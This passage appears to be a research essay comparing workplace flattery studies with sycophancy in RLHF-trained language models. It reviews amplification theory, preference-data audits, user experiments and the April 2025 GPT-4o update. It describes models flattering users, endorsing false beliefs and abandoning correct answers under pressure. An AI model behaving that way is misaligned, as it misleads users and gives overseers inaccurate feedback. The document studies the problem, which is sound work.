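Flattery can work even when the target doesn't believe it. In Vonk's experiments with college students, participants generally liked people who praised them whether or not they thought the praise was true, according to *Flattery may get you somewhere with employees*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN. A later experiment, *Sincere praise and flattery* (2023), found something similar with praise from a face on a screen. Participants could tell the flattery from the sincere praise, but they still liked the flattering face more than one that did not praise them, and found its feedback more reliable. They rated the sincere face higher still on both.

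Conscious scepticism may also fail to remove the whole effect of flattery. In 2010, Chan and Sengupta studied insincere flattery from marketers and distinguished people's immediate, automatic reaction to the flatterer from their considered opinion. The automatic reaction stayed favourable even when people saw the motive and corrected their considered opinion. It also influenced their later behaviour more, according to the American Marketing Association's *Research insight: even phony flattery helps close deals*. A supervisor who tries to ignore a compliment might therefore still feel slightly more favourable towards the employee who gave it, although the evidence concerns customers rather than supervisors.

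According to Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, Edward Jones used the term "autistic conspiracy" for exchanges in which neither the flatterer nor the target notices the ingratiation. "Autistic" here has the old sense of self-absorbed. Bystanders are outside this arrangement, and when a subordinate praises a superior, they have an obvious clue to the motive because the subordinate depends on the superior.

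However, bystanders are not necessarily more accurate judges than targets. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta found that people who observed seemingly sincere compliments spontaneously compared themselves with the person being praised. A coworker who hears the manager praised for his presentation may feel a little worse about her own and become irritated, whether or not the compliment was honest. The gap between targets' and observers' judgments may therefore come partly from observers' envy or excessive cynicism, not only from targets' vanity.

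The gap between how targets and observers rate a flatterer can also disappear. Cavazza and Guidetti asked Italian students to read a speech by a fictitious candidate who praised either the students' own group or another group. In their first experiment, with 63 participants, students rated the candidate highest after reading praise of their own department, slightly lower after praise of the philosophy department, and lowest after a speech without praise. Only the difference between the highest and lowest ratings was statistically significant. In a second experiment with more distant groups, university students and farmers, flattery improved the candidate's standing with both the flattered group and observers. Cavazza and Guidetti suggest that observers inferred from the praise that the candidate was kind. Students lose nothing when a politician praises farmers, however, whereas a coworker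 who sees an employee flatter their manager may be competing with that employee for the same bonus.

Peck and Levashina come closest to a test in a selection setting. They separated job interviews rated by the target of the impression management from those rated by an observer. The corrected correlations are below, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Tactics | Rating by the target | Rating by an observer |
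|---|---|---|
| All impression management | .27 (.19 to .35) | .11 (−.06 to .29) |
| Self-focused | .30 (.21 to .40) | .13 (−.19 to .46) |
| Other-focused, mainly ingratiation | .21 (.09 to .33) | .09 (.04 to .13) |

The correlations are more than twice as large for targets as for observers in every row, but this is weaker evidence of a real difference than it appears. The target figure for all tactics comes from 23 samples and 2,658 people, while the observer figure comes from only 8 samples and 943 people. The intervals overlap, and a rough calculation from them gives a range of −.03 to .35 for the difference of .16. The interval for observers of other-focused tactics is probably too narrow, because it reflects how closely four small samples happened to agree. Ordinary sampling error with 396 people would give a margin of about .10 in either direction.

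The comparison is also between different studies, not between an interviewer and an observer of the same interview, so the two groups of studies may have differed in questions, applicants or jobs.

If the difference is real, vanity can't fully explain it. The difference is at least as large for self-focused tactics as for ingratiation, and an applicant who boasts about his sales record isn't flattering the interviewer. Peck and Levashina suggest that interviewers have less attention left for separating charm from substance because they have to ask questions, keep the conversation going and judge the answers at the same time. This would apply to both kinds of tactics. The researchers had also considered the opposite possibility, that an active listener would notice more and filter out impression management better, but the correlations contradicted it.

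A defender of higher ratings could again reply that an interviewer experiences the applicant's manner directly, and may learn something about how he would treat customers that an observer misses. So even a firmly established gap between their ratings would make bias more likely without proving it. Peck and Levashina could not make this comparison for job performance, because the studies they pooled provided no usable ratings by observers. The preference data would have to be checked for a similar gap between chatbot users and labelers who judge other people's conversations.

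### What bystanders think of a leader who rewards flattery

Bystanders judge the target of flattery as well as the flatterer. In *Too Naïve to Lead*, Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023) tested how people see a leader who does a favour for someone who has just flattered him. They first surveyed 105 working professionals in Singapore, of whom 69% had seen a coworker flatter their leader. Of those, 39% thought the leader did not realise the compliments were meant to win favourable treatment. In response to a separate question, 39% said they had seen the leader grant the flatterer a favour. About six in ten of those favours included a pay rise or bonus. These are coworkers' impressions, and a coworker who missed out on a bonus may be quick to blame flattery.

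In the first experiment, 181 academics read about a PhD student at a conference who flatters a senior professor, then asks him to review a research statement and put in a good word with his hiring committee. The professor agrees in one version and refuses in the other. Readers rated the professor as more naive when he agreed (2.44 against 1.91 on a seven-point scale), and they also thought academia less fair.

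Both professors received the same flattery, so the experiment measures how readers judge a professor for rewarding a flatterer, not for being flattered. The professor who agreed to the favour looked worse partly because the one who refused looked better. When readers reported how their view of each professor's competence would change, on a scale from −3 to +3, the one who agreed scored 0.07, practically no change, while the one who refused scored 0.41. The naivety scores show a similar pattern. In a supplementary study by Rogers and colleagues, people rated leaders in general at 2.36 for naivety, so the professor who did the favour seemed about as naive as a typical leader, and the one who refused seemed unusually shrewd. But readers also came to see the professor who refused as colder and the one who agreed as considerably warmer.

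A second experiment replaced the imagined scene with a competition for a $10 bonus. The 164 participants each prepared a one-minute presentation, then saw messages in which a supposed rival praised the experimenter's intelligence and asked for tips. When the experimenter gave the tips, participants rated the experimenter as more naive (2.69 against 1.89) and the lab as less fair, and were less willing to sign up for another study with that experimenter. They did not rate the experimenter as less competent. Rogers and colleagues suggest that giving useful advice made the experimenter look knowledgeable, which offset the harm from seeming naive.

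The participants in this competition had good reason to be annoyed regardless of the flattery, because the experimenter had just helped their rival beat them. A version in which the rival asked for tips without flattering the experimenter would have shown how much of the reaction was due to the favour alone. A later study by Rogers and colleagues addresses this by comparing favours given after flattery with favours given for other reasons. In their later studies, observers also saw leaders they already knew as less competent, but did not see them as warmer.

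A leader can soften the reaction by showing that he knows the flatterer's motive, but PsyPost's *Flattery can harm leaders' reputations and their organization* reports that favours still led to some doubts about competence. A supervisor who worries about his reputation therefore has a reason to resist flattery when others are watching. But most appraisals happen in private, and coworkers may see the compliments but not the score.

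### When the motive shows

Targets sometimes suspect flattery, though they are slower to do so than bystanders. Vonk used the term "slime effect" for the suspicion and dislike that people arouse when they behave likeably towards their superiors. Whether a supervisor reacts this way seems to depend heavily on the employee's political skill, which Blickle, Frieder and Ferris (2018) define as the ability to understand others at work and use that knowledge to influence them. It includes reading people accurately, adapting to them, building useful contacts and, most relevant here, appearing sincere.

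Treadway and colleagues compared employees' reports of their own ingratiation with how much of it their supervisors noticed. Larsen gives the sample as 150 employees and 37 supervisors. Supervisors noticed when employees with little political skill ingratiated themselves more, and rated them lower on interpersonal facilitation. They noticed no increase when politically skilled employees did the same. According to Larsen, supervisors interpreted the skilled employees' efforts as helping people get along and thought better of those employees for it.

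This could mean that skilled employees disguise their flattery as teamwork, or that they make the team work better. The two explanations cannot be separated using the ratings, because the same supervisor described the behaviour and gave the score. The negative result for noticed ingratiation has a related weakness, since a supervisor who already dislikes an employee may describe her friendliness as sucking up when he would have called it charm in someone he liked. There were also only about four employees per supervisor, so a few cynical supervisors who saw flattery everywhere and scored everyone low could have contributed to the correlation.

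Other studies found a similar role for political skill. Harris, Zivnuska and colleagues (2007), in *The impact of political skill on impression management effectiveness*, matched 173 employees of a state agency with their supervisors and looked at five tactics, including ingratiation, self-promotion and intimidation. Politically skilled employees who used any of these tactics heavily received better evaluations. *Influence and promotability* found that women with high political skill were liked more when they used ingratiation. In a study of 228 supervisor-subordinate pairs in Chinese firms, *Ingratiation in the Workplace* found that politically skilled subordinates were better at hiding their ingratiation and that politically skilled supervisors were better at noticing it.

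These results may explain some of the disagreement between studies of ingratiation and ratings. Supervisors asked how much an employee ingratiates herself mostly count the attempts they recognized as insincere, so studies that use their reports will tend to find a weak or negative correlation with ratings. Employees also count the attempts that succeeded, so studies that ask them should find a higher correlation, even in the same office. Differences between workplaces in the mix of skilled and unskilled flatterers would add variation, which fits the very wide range of true correlations that Higgins's figures imply.

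Doubting a compliment is different from suspecting its motive, which may explain why noticed ingratiation goes with lower ratings even though the students in Vonk's experiments liked people whose compliments they did not believe. A manager who is told that his speech was the best of the conference may doubt it and still enjoy the remark. If an employee tells him this the day before her appraisal, he may wonder what she wants. Cavazza and Guidetti cite sales research in which a compliment lost its persuasive effect, or even backfired, once customers suspected an ulterior motive.

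## How training can enlarge a small bias in the labels

By Higgins's figures, a strongly ingratiating employee is rated only about 0.14 of a point higher on a five-point scale, and the higher rating does not by itself change how she behaves. In RLHF, the developer uses the ratings to train the model to produce more of whatever scored well, so labelers' slight preference for agreeable answers can make the model agree much more often.

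Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically when training enlarges a small bias in the labels. In their account, labelers choose agreeable answers a little too often, the reward model learns to score agreement above correction, and optimisation then makes high-scoring answers more common. The theory assumes that labelers have this bias, which can only be tested with real preference data.

### From labelers' choices to a reward for agreement

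In one of the paper's examples, a user thinks that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. One answer agrees, and another explains that muscle cannot become fat. Suppose the two are otherwise equally good and labelers choose the agreeable one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeable answer's best-fitting score is higher by ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20.

A real prompt has many possible answers of each kind, and labelers' preferences vary from pair to pair. To measure the bias on a prompt, Shapira and colleagues pair agreeing answers with correcting ones, weighting each by how often the starting model would give it. For each pair they take the chance P that labelers prefer the agreeing answer, convert it to log-odds, and average:

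B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)).

A positive B means labelers favour agreement. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes their choices exactly, B equals the mean reward gap, which is the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers.

B can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09, because B averages log-odds, and a 1% win rate is much further from zero in log-odds than a 60% win rate.

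This bias is towards whatever the user believes. Labelers could prefer a sceptical answer for a climate sceptic and an alarmed one for an alarmed user, so a developer who balances the data between the two sides of a debate will not remove it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that labelers may find agreement more supportive or may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers.

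### From the reward to the model's answers

Developers usually base the penalty for drifting from the starting model on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. Shapira and colleagues use β for the strength of optimisation, so a larger β lets the model move further in pursuit of reward. The best possible solution then has a simple form:

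new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z.

Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose that 30% of the starting model's answers agree with the false belief about muscle, and that every agreeing answer scores 0.20 higher than every correction. The ratio of agreeing to correcting answers starts at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Optimisation multiplies this ratio by e^(0.20β).

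| Optimisation strength β | Ratio multiplied by | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 1.00 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.22 | 34% |
| 5 | 2.73 | 54% |
| 10 | 7.44 | 76% |

At a strength of 10, the model agrees with the false belief about three-quarters of the time, although labelers preferred agreement in only 55% of comparisons.

The general result covers answers whose scores vary. Let a be 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Then

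change in the share that agrees = Cov(a, e^(β × reward)) / Z.

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Agreement therefore increases exactly when the starting model's agreeing answers have larger weights e^(β × reward), on average, than its corrections. If p is the starting share of agreeing answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, the covariance is p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀). In the example, at a strength of 5, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.73 = 0.36. Dividing by Z = 1.52 gives 0.24, which is the rise in agreement from 30% to 54%.

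The factor p(1 − p) is small when the starting model nearly always answers the same way, so optimisation changes its behaviour less. A model that reliably gives the right answer whatever the user thinks therefore has little sycophancy to amplify. If the starting model agreed with the false belief only 1% of the time, the same reward gap at a strength of 5 would raise that to 2.7%.

When optimisation is weak, only the average scores matter:

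change ≈ β × p(1 − p) × mean reward gap.

This is the mean-gap condition. Agreement rises when the gap is positive and falls when it is negative. For β = 1, the predicted rise in the example is 4.2 percentage points, and the exact rise is 4.4.

Under stronger optimisation, the highest-scoring answers matter more than the averages. In the earlier case, where one agreeing answer in ten is terrible and B is −0.09, agreement would still rise from 30% to about 37% at a strength of only 1, because optimisation nearly eliminates the terrible answers and makes the other agreeing answers more common. The reverse can also happen. If every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 1% score 3, weak optimisation increases agreement. Above a strength of about 2.2, the corrections that score 3 become so common that agreement falls below its starting share.

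A developer can also use a reward model without further training, by generating several answers and returning the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Only the order of the scores matters, so even a tiny advantage can have a large effect. If every agreeing answer in the example outscored every correction by any margin, choosing the highest-scoring of four answers would return an agreeing one 76% of the time. In practice, scores also vary for other reasons, which weakens the effect.

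### How far to trust the numbers

The percentages in the table are for an ideal case with unlimited labels, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and training that reaches the exact optimum. They are also for labels that each record one person's choice. Training on majority votes would exaggerate a preference that labelers share.

The strengths of 1, 5 and 10 do not correspond to fixed settings in real systems, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Most developers quote the inverse of β, called the KL coefficient. Lamparth's team used a coefficient of 0.02, which corresponds to a β of 50. In the muscle example, a β of 50 would push agreement above 99.9% at the optimum, but a real run stops long before reaching it.

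The link between labelers' bias and the reward is also less secure when the bias is small. If Bradley–Terry only approximates how labelers choose, Shapira and colleagues can guarantee a reward gap in favour of agreement only when

B > ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

Here ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted choice probabilities, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 10% and 90% and B is 0.20, the theorem guarantees that the reward model picks up the bias only when the average error is below 1.8 percentage points. A less accurate reward model may still pick it up. In one constructed case from the paper, with four possible answers, B is 0.32 and the mean reward gap is −0.07.

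### What happened with real reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often three public reward models favour agreement. The models had about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and all were trained on human comparisons. The questions came from SycophancyEval, a test set that adds a user's opinion to factual questions from collections such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others they challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?"

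For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. The supportive answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The share was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size.

Correction therefore scored higher on most prompts, and the 30–40% may overstate the problem. The instruction to support the user also barred the model from admitting that the user could be wrong, so a reward model that favours confident or encouraging prose would score those answers higher for their style. The researchers acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. In some of their prompts, the user suggests the correct answer, and one of their examples asks for the model's favourite colour. Rewarding agreement is not a mistake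 in such cases, so if they count towards the 30–40%, the share for false beliefs could be lower.

The second experiment tested whether these reward gaps predict behaviour. The researchers took a version of Llama 3 that had not yet had preference training, generated several answers to each prompt, and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. This result is less surprising because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the answers, although the answers used for sorting came from a different model.

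They also compared the Llama model with a version trained with reinforcement learning, and found the latter more sycophantic. This agrees with the theory but is weaker evidence, since they used existing open-source models and did not vary the training reward.

### When sycophancy appears in training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models become much more sycophantic during preference training, as they should if it were the main source of sycophancy. It used three open model families whose developers release a version from each stage of training. On three tests of sycophancy, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic before preference training as after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, reduced it in four, and left one unchanged.

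One would expect mixed results if the reward favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others. But they are evidence against the idea that preference training creates most of the sycophancy. Yang and colleagues attribute more of it to supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which the model learns from example answers. However, other AI models wrote many of those examples, and those models may have become sycophantic through their own preference training.

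The answer also depends on the kind of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 versions of open models in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. The models gave weight to a claim in the prompt even before any fine-tuning, but they mostly did not abandon an answer when the user objected until after fine-tuning or preference training.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo 3 gave up a correct answer when the user objected 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time after it. The training method learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points in the same model on their own test of user objections, so the size of the measured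 effect depends heavily on the test.

A preference for agreement does not seem to have been the cause. The preferred answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time, which looks like a strong bias against sycophancy.

Blank and colleagues traced the rise to the models that had written the answers. In about half the pairs, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a much smaller one wrote the rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to objections. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, while training on them with the labels swapped produced 0.6%. The trained model had apparently picked up the large model's habits from answers that contained no visible sycophancy.

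Sycophancy can therefore grow in preference training without the bias that Shapira and colleagues describe. Their mechanism may still operate elsewhere, because AI models rather than human labelers supplied these preferences. Their theory also treats each prompt separately, so it cannot predict how training on ordinary requests will affect a model's response to an objection.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

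Shapira and colleagues propose to cancel the amplification by changing the reward:

corrected reward = reward − λa, on prompts that contain a false belief.

The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is λ = (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if agreement would not have risen without it. In the muscle example, λ is 0.20 at every strength, equal to the advantage that labelers' bias had created, and the share of agreeing answers stays at 30%. The penalty prevents training from adding sycophancy but does not remove what the starting model already had. Among models that agree no more than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is closest, in KL divergence, to the model that ordinary RLHF would have produced.

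To apply the penalty, the developer has to detect whether an answer endorses the user's belief, which is hard when the endorsement is implicit or consists of leaving out objections. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, since penalising all agreement would penalise correct answers, such as confirming that Paris is the capital of France. Training may also teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses, because those answers escape the penalty.

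The paper proves these properties but does not test the penalty. Papadatos and Freedman had already tested a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They used a simple classifier to detect signs of sycophancy inside the reward model and subtracted a penalty for them from the reward, which reduced sycophancy in several open models.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, found a way to avoid deciding which beliefs are false. They removed the user's opinion from the prompt, generated new answers, and had an AI judge check whether the substance had changed. An answer that stays the same is probably sincere, even if it agrees with the user. Penalising the changes made the trained models substantially less sensitive to users' opinions, including on topics left out of training. The method requires generating and judging extra answers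 for every response scored.

Their original reward favoured sycophancy even though AI models, not people, had ranked the answers. Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from AI models or explicit rules could avoid human labelers' biases, but this result shows that AI feedback can also favour sycophancy.

Penalising one fault can also cause others. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised a small Llama model for long answers, its answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither change occurred when they trained it without the penalty. A penalty for agreement might similarly lead a model to flatter users in ways that the detector does not cover. A developer would have to check for this in the answers the model gives after training, because a reward model can pass a test on a fixed set of answers and still cause new problems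 when used in training.

### Selection in place of a motive

An employee has far less evidence than a training run about what pleases her rater. She would need about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 55% preference from a coin toss at the usual 5% significance level, but she gets only one appraisal a year. She can watch her supervisor's face when she compliments him, but a bias that small would be hard to notice in one relationship. OLMo 3's preference stage used 260,000 pairs of answers. With that much data, training can pick up a preference too slight for any one labeler to notice.

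The employee also adapts to one supervisor. She can stop flattering him if he dislikes it, and what she learned about him may be useless with his successor. A reward model, by contrast, combines the choices of many labelers, and the model trained on it applies their shared preferences in conversations with people who never labeled anything.

Promotion is the closest workplace equivalent to this kind of selection. Suppose 30% of new employees are flatterers, and at each level flatterers are 1.22 times as likely to be promoted as everyone else. After five promotions, 54% of those remaining would be flatterers, and after ten, 76%. These figures match the table because the arithmetic is the same. This can happen even if no employee becomes more of a flatterer and nobody wants flatterers to run the company.

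Training can likewise produce flattery without any intention to please. If the starting model agrees with a false belief in some answers and corrects it in others, and the agreeing answers score higher, optimisation will make agreement more common. This selection can sustain flattery in a model as a motive does in a person.

Du and colleagues argue that ingratiation without a motive is a "fundamentally different" phenomenon. People flatter within a hierarchy and, over repeated meetings, adjust their deference to a particular superior's personality. A model has no career to advance and applies the same general tendencies to every user and topic. It may also abandon its position within a single conversation as soon as the user objects. Du and colleagues accept, though, that people may respond to flattery from a model much as they would to flattery from a person.

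These differences are a good reason not to expect findings about employees' motives or political skill to carry over to models. Supervisors partly protect themselves from flattery by considering what the flatterer wants, but a chatbot isn't seeking a pay rise or promotion, so its compliments don't give labelers that reason for suspicion. Labelers might therefore discount flattery less than supervisors do, which would increase the bias in their choices.

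## What audits of preference data and deployed models show

The amplification theory assumes that labelers choose agreeable answers a little too often. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found early evidence that they do. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public collection of crowdworkers' choices released by the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen, with the other features held equal.

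Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which reply people preferred. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%. The 55% preference in the muscle example is therefore realistic. Crowdworkers also favoured truthful replies.

Because the regression controlled for truthfulness, the preference for agreement was probably not just a preference for correct answers. But the regression estimated only one average effect of agreement, so it could not show whether crowdworkers liked agreement with false beliefs as much as agreement with true ones. Sharma and colleagues tested false beliefs separately by comparing a reply that convincingly confirmed a user's misconception with one that corrected it. People tended to prefer the correction, but not reliably.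 The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 also did not reliably prefer the correction. Optimising answers against it increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

Later work found that much of the preference for agreement is harmless. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mostly at Meta, audited HH-RLHF again, along with two other sets of human choices. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users vote between replies from two models, and in Community Alignment, annotators from five countries choose among four replies. The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each set and kept the 41,783 in which the user made at least one claim.

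An AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, first classified each claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of values, or impossible to verify. It then scored each reply on a seven-point scale from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). It flagged a reply for inappropriate agreement if the reply failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

In one of the researchers' examples, a user plans to ruin her landlord's ratings from multiple accounts because he ignored black mould for six months and her daughter became ill. A good reply sympathises with her anger and suggests one honest, detailed review. A sycophantic reply also sympathises, but it counts as inappropriate agreement because it goes along with the plan to post fake reviews.

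Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked the grader against human judgments in two ways. Three of the researchers labelled 299 replies and discussed their disagreements. The grader matched their majority on 275, and all 24 errors were replies that it flagged and the majority did not. Five experts then agreed on labels for 99 more examples, and the grader matched 92 of them.

These checks concern whether a reply agreed inappropriately. The audit's main results depend on a finer judgment about which of two replies agreed more, and AI graders often differ on this. When the researchers compared three graders, any two gave the same answer for only 54–61% of reply pairs, a kappa of .29 to .41 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Human specialists can find this sort of judgment hard too. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional-support replies, two experts reached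 a kappa of .80 on how much a reply soothed the user but only .40 on how much it endorsed them. Inconsistent measurement tends to hide real differences, so it is unlikely to have created the audit's results.

### How large the preference is

The audit's main measure is a gap, calculated as how often the more agreeable reply was preferred minus how often the less agreeable one was. The last column below shows the more agreeable reply's share of wins, excluding ties.

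| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Preferred reply less agreeable | Gap (points) | Share of wins without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

All three graders found a positive gap in every dataset, with the smallest in Community Alignment. HH-RLHF is the collection Sharma and colleagues used, so its gap confirms their reading of the data but isn't evidence from a new group of labelers. The audit also cites Cheng and colleagues' study of four preference datasets, which found more flattery and validation in preferred replies than in rejected ones, though the differences were again small.

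Much of the gap comes from cases where the user was right. For inappropriate agreement alone, the gap was +2.3 points in HH-RLHF, +2.0 in Chatbot Arena and +0.1 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because labelers generally prefer agreement.

But the gaps are small partly because labelers rarely had to choose between a reply that agreed inappropriately and one that didn't. In 80–87% of comparisons, both replies agreed inappropriately or neither did, and such pairs give a reward model little information about unwarranted agreement. When only one reply agreed inappropriately, it won about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The preference in the first two datasets is about as strong as the one in the muscle example, which optimisation could turn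 into a large rise in agreement.

These percentages may overstate the bias. The grader flagged some replies that people considered acceptable, and the calculation does not control for other differences between the replies, such as length or clarity. Chatbot Arena usually pairs replies from different models, so an agreeable reply may have won because a better model wrote it.

Labelers disliked unwarranted criticism more consistently than they liked unwarranted agreement. When only one of two replies wrongly challenged a valid claim, that reply won about 26% of the time in Chatbot Arena and about 40% in the other two datasets. This preference is reasonable, since a chatbot that disputes correct statements is annoying as well as inaccurate. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when the data contain many valid claims, even a justified preference for agreement can teach a model to associate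 agreement in general with reward.

### Whether being the target explains the differences

Targets of ingratiation seem to rate it more favourably than observers do. The three datasets put raters in different positions, so comparing them roughly tests whether the same is true of AI replies. Chatbot Arena voters are targets because they judge answers to their own messages. HH-RLHF crowdworkers were asked to choose as if they had written the requests. Community Alignment is harder to place, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that its annotators may have judged replies with values more explicitly in mind.

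If being the target of ingratiation affects raters' judgments, Chatbot Arena should show the strongest preference for unwarranted agreement. The table gives the gap in percentage points for several kinds of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
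| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Invalid, from a user who welcomes criticism | +6.7 | −3.5 | +4.1 |

The results for invalid moral and interpersonal claims fit the prediction very well. Arena voters strongly preferred replies that agreed with these claims, crowdworkers playing the user slightly preferred them, and Community Alignment annotators leaned towards the less agreeable reply. One would also expect the target's vanity to matter most for these claims, because correcting someone's account of a quarrel implies that they behaved badly.

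The effect of stakes is also consistent with this explanation. As the possible harm from a mistaken claim rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. People with a real problem may want reassurance more when the problem is serious, while crowdworkers who only imagine the problem can calmly choose the warning.

Across all claims, however, inappropriate agreement had about the same advantage in HH-RLHF as in Chatbot Arena. When users with invalid claims seemed open to criticism, Arena voters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply, while the other two groups preferred the more agreeable one. Being the target therefore does not always make people favour agreement, and may do so mainly when they have already made up their minds.

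The +23.4 is also the most extreme of many figures, and it may rest on few comparisons, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues report any category with more than 100. If this category had only slightly more than 100 comparisons in each dataset, the 20-point difference between Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF would be about as large as its margin of error.

Even a precise difference could have several causes, because the datasets differ in their prompts, models and instructions as well as in the raters' role. Chatbot Arena has the largest share of users who signal that they want validation, and preferences for agreeable replies were generally stronger in such conversations. Language does not explain the small gap in Community Alignment, however, since the gap was only +0.7 points among the English examples.

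### Experiments with users and outsiders

A direct test would have users and outsiders rate the same replies to the users' own messages. Several experiments approximate this test by studying one side of the comparison.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) studied the people who receive sycophantic responses. They used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, one of which had only the instructions for the task. Of the other three, an "objective" version was also told to put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic version to avoid direct criticism, and a strongly sycophantic version to agree even when that made it less accurate. In one study, 200 people discussed three policy questions with a version chosen at random. In another, 198 people used one version to get feedback on two emails.

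When a simulated user repeatedly disputed answers to factual questions, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. Yet participants found the objective version less respectful and satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. In the writing task, its advice did not lead to detectably better emails, so participants lost little by preferring a more agreeable assistant.

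Participants did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test. A developer relying on ratings like these would have reason not to make the model more critical, but little reason to make it more flattering. However, each study had about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a small benefit from extra flattery.

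*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants. In one, participants considered hypothetical conflicts, and in the other they discussed conflicts from their own lives with a live chatbot. According to Naveed and Fain, sycophantic replies made people more confident in their position and less willing to repair the relationship. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that users can prefer and trust such advice. Participants were in the user's role in both experiments, so the results cannot show whether an outsider would have rated the replies differently.

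Outsiders may also misunderstand what a user needs. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), human and AI annotators labelled the emotions in posts whose writers had already labelled their own. The annotators' agreement with the writers ranged from a kappa of 0 to .45, depending on the emotion. An outside annotator who rejects a comforting reply may be resisting flattery or may have missed that the user was upset.

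### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is the best-known case in which user feedback apparently made a deployed model more sycophantic. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions three days later and began restoring the previous version the next day.

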